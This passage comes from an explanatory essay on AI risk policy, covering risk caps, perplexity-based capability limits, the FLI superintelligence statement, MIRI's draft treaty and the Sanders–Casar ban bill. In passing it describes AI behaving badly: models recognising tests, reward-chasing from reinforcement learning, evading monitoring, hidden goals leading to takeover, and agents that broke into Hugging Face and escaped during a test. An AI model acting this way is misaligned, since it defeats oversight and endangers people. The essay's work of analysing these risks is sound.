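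Gan finds less support for a late pause than Bostrom does. A later pause is clearly better only if more capable AI makes safety research more productive and early safety knowledge also loses much of its value. If productivity triples and half the knowledge is lost, the best time to start the pause is after about nine months, but this lowers total risk only from 30 to 27 percent.

All these results depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan worked backward from the AI Futures Project's guess that its cap could reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent, and treated this as the effect of a 12-month pause. That would mean each month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. The model assumes this guess, so it cannot confirm that the guess is right. If half of the early knowledge stopped working as AI became more capable, Gan's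 plan would need safety research to be more productive than the guess implies. Yudkowsky would expect worse, since he thinks some faults appear only in an AI too powerful to stop.

The model's main results also exclude any danger after an AI outperforms the top human experts, on the assumption that people still control it and that it can help make its successors safe. At that point, a Friendly AI project would still face its most dangerous step.

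### Why nobody could certify 1 percent

Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1, 1 and 5 percent. With equal weights, the average is about 2 percent, and the company is over the limit. If the government gives the highest estimate a weight of 10 percent and each of the others 45 percent, the average is just under 1 percent, and the company can continue. No assessor has a track record of predicting AI takeovers, so the government can't use past accuracy to choose the weights.

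Experience could not show in time that the risk was below the cap either. To be 95 percent confident that the risk is below 1 percent a month, the government would need about 300 company-months without a catastrophe, which would take three companies more than eight years. The AI would also change many times in that period. Even if all 54 company-months in the group's example passed safely, the true risk could still be as high as 5.4 percent a month at the same confidence level.

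The AI Futures Project notes that METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, gave no numerical estimate of risk in its report on the leading companies. METR later investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's statement that the published version lacks some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Even if assessors saw everything, outsiders would have trouble checking their work.

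The assessors would also have to agree on what they were predicting. A takeover could happen in steps, and the group suggests early signs, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's own data center, and late ones, such as a billion deaths. Governments may be unable to act by the time the late signs appear, but the early signs are vaguer and harder to agree on.

Companies would press assessors to find their AI safe. A hostile government could also use the assessors' judgment to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a fixed limit on computing power. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet and that models often recognize tests, so good results may not predict how a model behaves elsewhere.

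### Limits on capability instead of risk

Regulators could limit something easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed this in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build a superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

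Unlike Yudkowsky's plan for a Friendly AI, Altman and Brockman's plan would limit an AI's intelligence even if its goals were good. They think that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

They would base the limits mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki had explained the idea eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He reported the logarithm of models' perplexity on OpenAI's own computer code, where lower is better. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece a probability of 37 percent. A model that scored about 0.76, or 47 percent, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further powerful abilities between 0.70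 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. He wants companies to set a first limit and not pass it until they can monitor AI much better, for example with a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

Pachocki admitted that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements made after this first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He compared the scores of OpenAI's models with a capability index that Anthropic uses. The figures below come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026).

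| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Kaplan warned that a limit on perplexity alone could push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. He would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, outside auditors inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop the next one.

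Companies could also manipulate the scores. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text worse than it could, and so look less advanced. They consider a limit on perplexity useful but weaker than other proposals. They concede that it would be harder to game than a rule requiring companies to argue convincingly that their AI is safe. The risk cap proposed by the AI Futures Project, for which they write, depends on arguments of that kind.

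According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has not said how anyone would enforce its proposed limits or what part governments would play. The company wants the first limit to depend on whether developers can monitor their models. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that OpenAI accepts that applying the standards will take some judgment. Someone would still have to decide whether a company's safeguards were adequate, and a more accurate measure of capability would not show how likely those safeguards were to fail.

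## A ban until experts and the public agree it is safe

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed it. According to the Center for AI Safety, they include five Nobel laureates and public figures from the political left and right.

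### What scientists would have to agree on

The word "will" makes the scientific condition stricter than it may look, because scientists would have to judge the builders as well as the design. They could agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that a company racing its competitors would use it.

The statement doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk, but each scientist would need at least a rough threshold to judge whether an AI is safe. One expert may call an AI safe if the risk of extinction is below 1 percent, and another only if it is below one in a million. A consensus based on the first threshold would permit 10,000 times as much risk as one based on the second.

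This vagueness makes no difference yet, because experts are far from agreeing on either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In the survey, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

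Requiring a consensus protects against a team that overrates its own design, but it protects less against a mistake that all the experts share. For example, the experts who reviewed the particle colliders missed a flaw in the cosmic-ray argument.

### Who can accept the risk for everyone

Anyone who accepts the risk of a superintelligence accepts it for other people too. Häggström rejected requiring unanimous consent as excessive. But under majority rule, 51 percent of voters could impose a risk of death on the other 49 percent, and on children and later generations, who have no vote.

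Elected governments already accept smaller risks on behalf of their citizens. For example, British ministers judged the remaining danger at Canvey Island just tolerable. The island's residents could vote in British elections, but most of the people whom an American superintelligence would endanger cannot vote in the United States.

The institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, objects that companies are proceeding without "broad public consent". In a poll released with the statement, 64 percent agreed with it and 5 percent supported the status quo, as thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Tegmark, who heads the institute, later said that 95 percent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. That figure counts everyone who did not choose the status quo, including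 the roughly 31 percent who chose neither position and may have been undecided.

The 64 percent did not specify an acceptable level of risk either. The Center for AI Safety describes them as opposing superintelligence at least until someone proves it safe and controllable. Three people could share that view even if one would accept no risk, one would accept a risk of one in a million, and one, who is seriously ill, would accept 2 percent for the chance of a cure. The poll would count all three alike, but only the third would consent if builders showed that the risk was 1 percent.

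A lack of concern doesn't show consent either, because someone who isn't worried may believe the risk is zero. A poll on what people would accept would have to state the risk, the expected benefits and the alternative, such as waiting ten years. Even then, people's answers might change as quickly as the risk estimates did during the hour-long event at Harvard.

In November 2026, some Americans cast binding votes on local data center measures, though not on a superintelligence ban. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes reports that about 45 of these measures were on the ballot and that voters passed about 33 restrictive ones. Voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

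A ban also affects people who have not agreed to it, including those who would die while waiting for a cure that a superintelligence might have found. Supporters can answer that a ban leaves people with dangers they already face, whereas launching a superintelligence adds a new one. That is a good reason to make the builders prove their case, but a ban could still last too long to be justified.

### The argument for stopping now

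Yudkowsky and Soares argue for an immediate ban in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train an AI until its behavior scores well, but many different goals could produce the same good behavior during training. The book compares this with evolution, which favored humans who had many children but produced people who invented contraception once they were clever enough. A superintelligence would have far more options than it had in training, so its real goals could lead it to do things its developers never saw in training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect very few such goals to leave room for people, and expect the AI to win any conflict. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they conclude that people lose control by default.

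The claim is less absolute than the title because it covers only AI built with anything like current techniques and understanding, so better understanding could end the need for a ban. Critics also doubt that the argument shows death is nearly certain. According to Lawfare's review, it depends on three unsettled questions: how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned AI would overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. If Yudkowsky and Soares had an independent 80 percent chance of being right on each question, they would have about a 51 percent chance of being right on all three. That risk is much lower than the title suggests, but almost no one would accept it if waiting were a real option.

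### How a worse alternative lowered Yudkowsky's bar

In 2008 Yudkowsky refused to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe, but by 2022 he was willing to accept a large risk. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay from MIRI, he writes that he would take a powerful AI with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, if it also carried out a "pivotal act". He uses the term for an action large enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He does not recommend this, and uses it only to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

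He accepted so much risk because he thought holding back was worse. If a cautious team held back, he expected that other developers would soon build a deadly AI and that a weak, safe AI could not stop them. The essay therefore applies the exception for near-certain doom that he and Nesov had agreed on in 2008.

Yudkowsky said he would accept a 50 percent risk, but he did not expect anyone to stop there. He thought nearly all the difficulty lay in getting the risk below near-certainty, and that a team that managed this could probably reach 5 percent with slightly more effort.

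The essay also says that removing the time limit would require progress in both computer hardware and software to stop completely, everywhere on Earth. In 2022 he did not consider this realistic, but he now campaigns for something close to it. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, he told the New York Times that he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down.

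If a ban is possible, holding back is worth more, so the acceptable risk is lower. The table uses the break-even formula, with success worth 100 and extinction worth 0. It assumes that reckless developers would fail 98 percent of the time and that a long enough ban would lead to a design with a 10 percent risk.

| What happens if a careful team holds back | Value of holding back | Break-even risk |
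|---|---|---|
| Reckless developers build soon | 2 | 98% |
| A ban has a 50% chance of lasting long enough | 46 | 54% |
| A ban has a 90% chance of lasting long enough | 81 | 19% |

On these numbers, launching with a 50 percent risk is better than holding back if the ban has an even chance of failing, but much worse if the ban will probably last. Yudkowsky's 2022 bar therefore makes sense only for someone who expects a ban to fail.

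### What MIRI's draft agreement would forbid

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted an international agreement to show how a prohibition could work. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low, about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. People could keep using existing AI.

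To enforce these limits, governments would locate AI chips and monitor their use. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed about 10^15 useful operations a second, together they would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. A small hidden group could therefore break the monitoring rule quickly but would struggle to complete a forbidden run.

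A limit on computation weakens as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then after five years a run at the limit would produce an AI that would take 32 times as much computation to build today. The draft therefore also restricts research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

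The agreement would last for "potentially decades", until people can develop superintelligence without catastrophic risk. Scher and colleagues call a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, noting that the nuclear industry guards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They do not say what chance would be acceptable. The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council that other powerful states could join later. The council would presumably decide when to lift the restrictions, so in practice the decision could rest with two governments rather than with the scientists and the public, whose consent the 2025 statement demands.

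### The bill in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. According to their announcement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the act would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which arguably describes systems already in use.

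The bill would also pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had safety rules and a review process. Companies would then submit plans before development and get approval before public release, as Roll Call reports in *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would decide how safe a system has to be. The ban on superintelligence has no end condition, so even if all scientists agreed it was safe, the ban would remain until Congress passed another law.

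Sen. Bernie Sanders said in his office's announcement of the bill, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that "people throughout the world must determine that future." But the bill would give people outside the United States a say only through the international agreements it directs the government to seek.

The widest provision bans any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) notes that the bill lists six such traits and that a system needs only one to be banned. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say that today's models can automate such research, so by their own description the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current systems. Someone who fears self-improvement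 may want that, but the bill's supporters should then defend it as a ban on existing AI. The penalties include up to 20 years in prison and apply to both reckless and intentional violations.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill. The Senate and House versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, are still in committee and will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Casar wants the next Congress to consider a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. President Trump, who rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, could veto such a ban.

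### Whether anyone could show that it is safe

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, argued against a ban in a debate with Tegmark, published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. He said a law would have to define superintelligence and would probably ban useful systems too. He imagined an AI that has largely solved mathematics, speeds up science, and is better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would necessarily be dangerous.

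Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires each company to measure a drug's harms and benefits, and independent experts then decide whether to allow it, instead of the agency listing every possible side effect and banning the drugs that cause them. An AI company would similarly have to show that it can keep a very powerful system under control.

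Ball pointed out that Tegmark's approach is a licensing system rather than a ban, and that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators ask manufacturers for evidence about particular parts, such as the metal in a turbine blade, rather than proof that an aircraft will never crash. Tegmark's approach avoids the problem of definition, but Ball is right that AI developers have no comparable list of parts and tests. A strict regulator would have to refuse every license until one existed, which would amount to a ban.

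Ball also argued that researchers cannot tell whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. If so, the scientific consensus that would end the ban may never form. Supporters of a ban can reply that researchers could use the time to study weaker systems and develop better theory. But Ball's objection is stronger if Yudkowsky is right that some faults appear only in an AI too powerful to stop. A ban would remove the deadline, but the builders would still have only one try, which Yudkowsky considers a terrible challenge even with unlimited time.

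If decades of research produced no consensus, that would be some evidence that superintelligence is too dangerous to build. It might also mean that the experts had become too cautious, or that the officials in charge had come to prefer the ban.

Ball said 0.01 percent when asked for his probability of catastrophe, but later explained that he had made the number up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Still, a 0.01 percent risk of killing everyone is about two million times the limit of 1 in 20 billion obtained by extending the British criterion for industrial accidents to extinction. Even people who think a catastrophe is very unlikely would need a reason to allow AI so much more risk than a chemical plant.

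Ball also suspected that companies would not release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Withholding the model would help only if the danger began with release, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped during a test.

### Countries that ignore the ban

A ban in one country could let another take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, but the two countries did not enforce the ban elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Casar told reporters that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

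Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their book's website, that leaders who understood the danger would not want to build a superintelligence, because they would die too. They say that if one country went ahead anyway, the others should be ready to use military force as a last resort, and they cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 as a precedent.

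They concede that a country might take the risk if its leaders saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and only a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. But 5 percent is the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their answer therefore works only if governments come to see the danger as much greater than the typical researcher does. Otherwise the ban would have to rely more on inspections and threats.

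They also point out that the world has managed nuclear weapons for more than eighty years, and suggest that this might be enough time to prepare for superintelligence. But nuclear treaties did not stop North Korea from building a bomb. The world could survive that because North Korea has not used its weapons, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, building a single superintelligence would be fatal. If there were a 1 percent chance each year that someone evaded the ban and built one, the ban would have a 45 percent chance of lasting eighty years. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance would be 92 percent.

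### Power and lost benefits

Ball fears that a ban would create a monopoly. If only an officially approved group may study superintelligence, that group, perhaps a cartel of governments, could itself become dangerous. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the present course is riskier. Their plan would limit this danger by having the United States and China check on each other and by stopping the most advanced work instead of moving it to one laboratory. It would still give officials great power over who may own chips and what researchers may study.

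A ban would also give up benefits. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026) that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and says he is excited about medical breakthroughs. Existing and specialized systems could still produce some of them. But if certain cures require a superintelligence, nobody could have them until the ban ended, and if it lasted eighty years, nearly every adult now alive would die before then.
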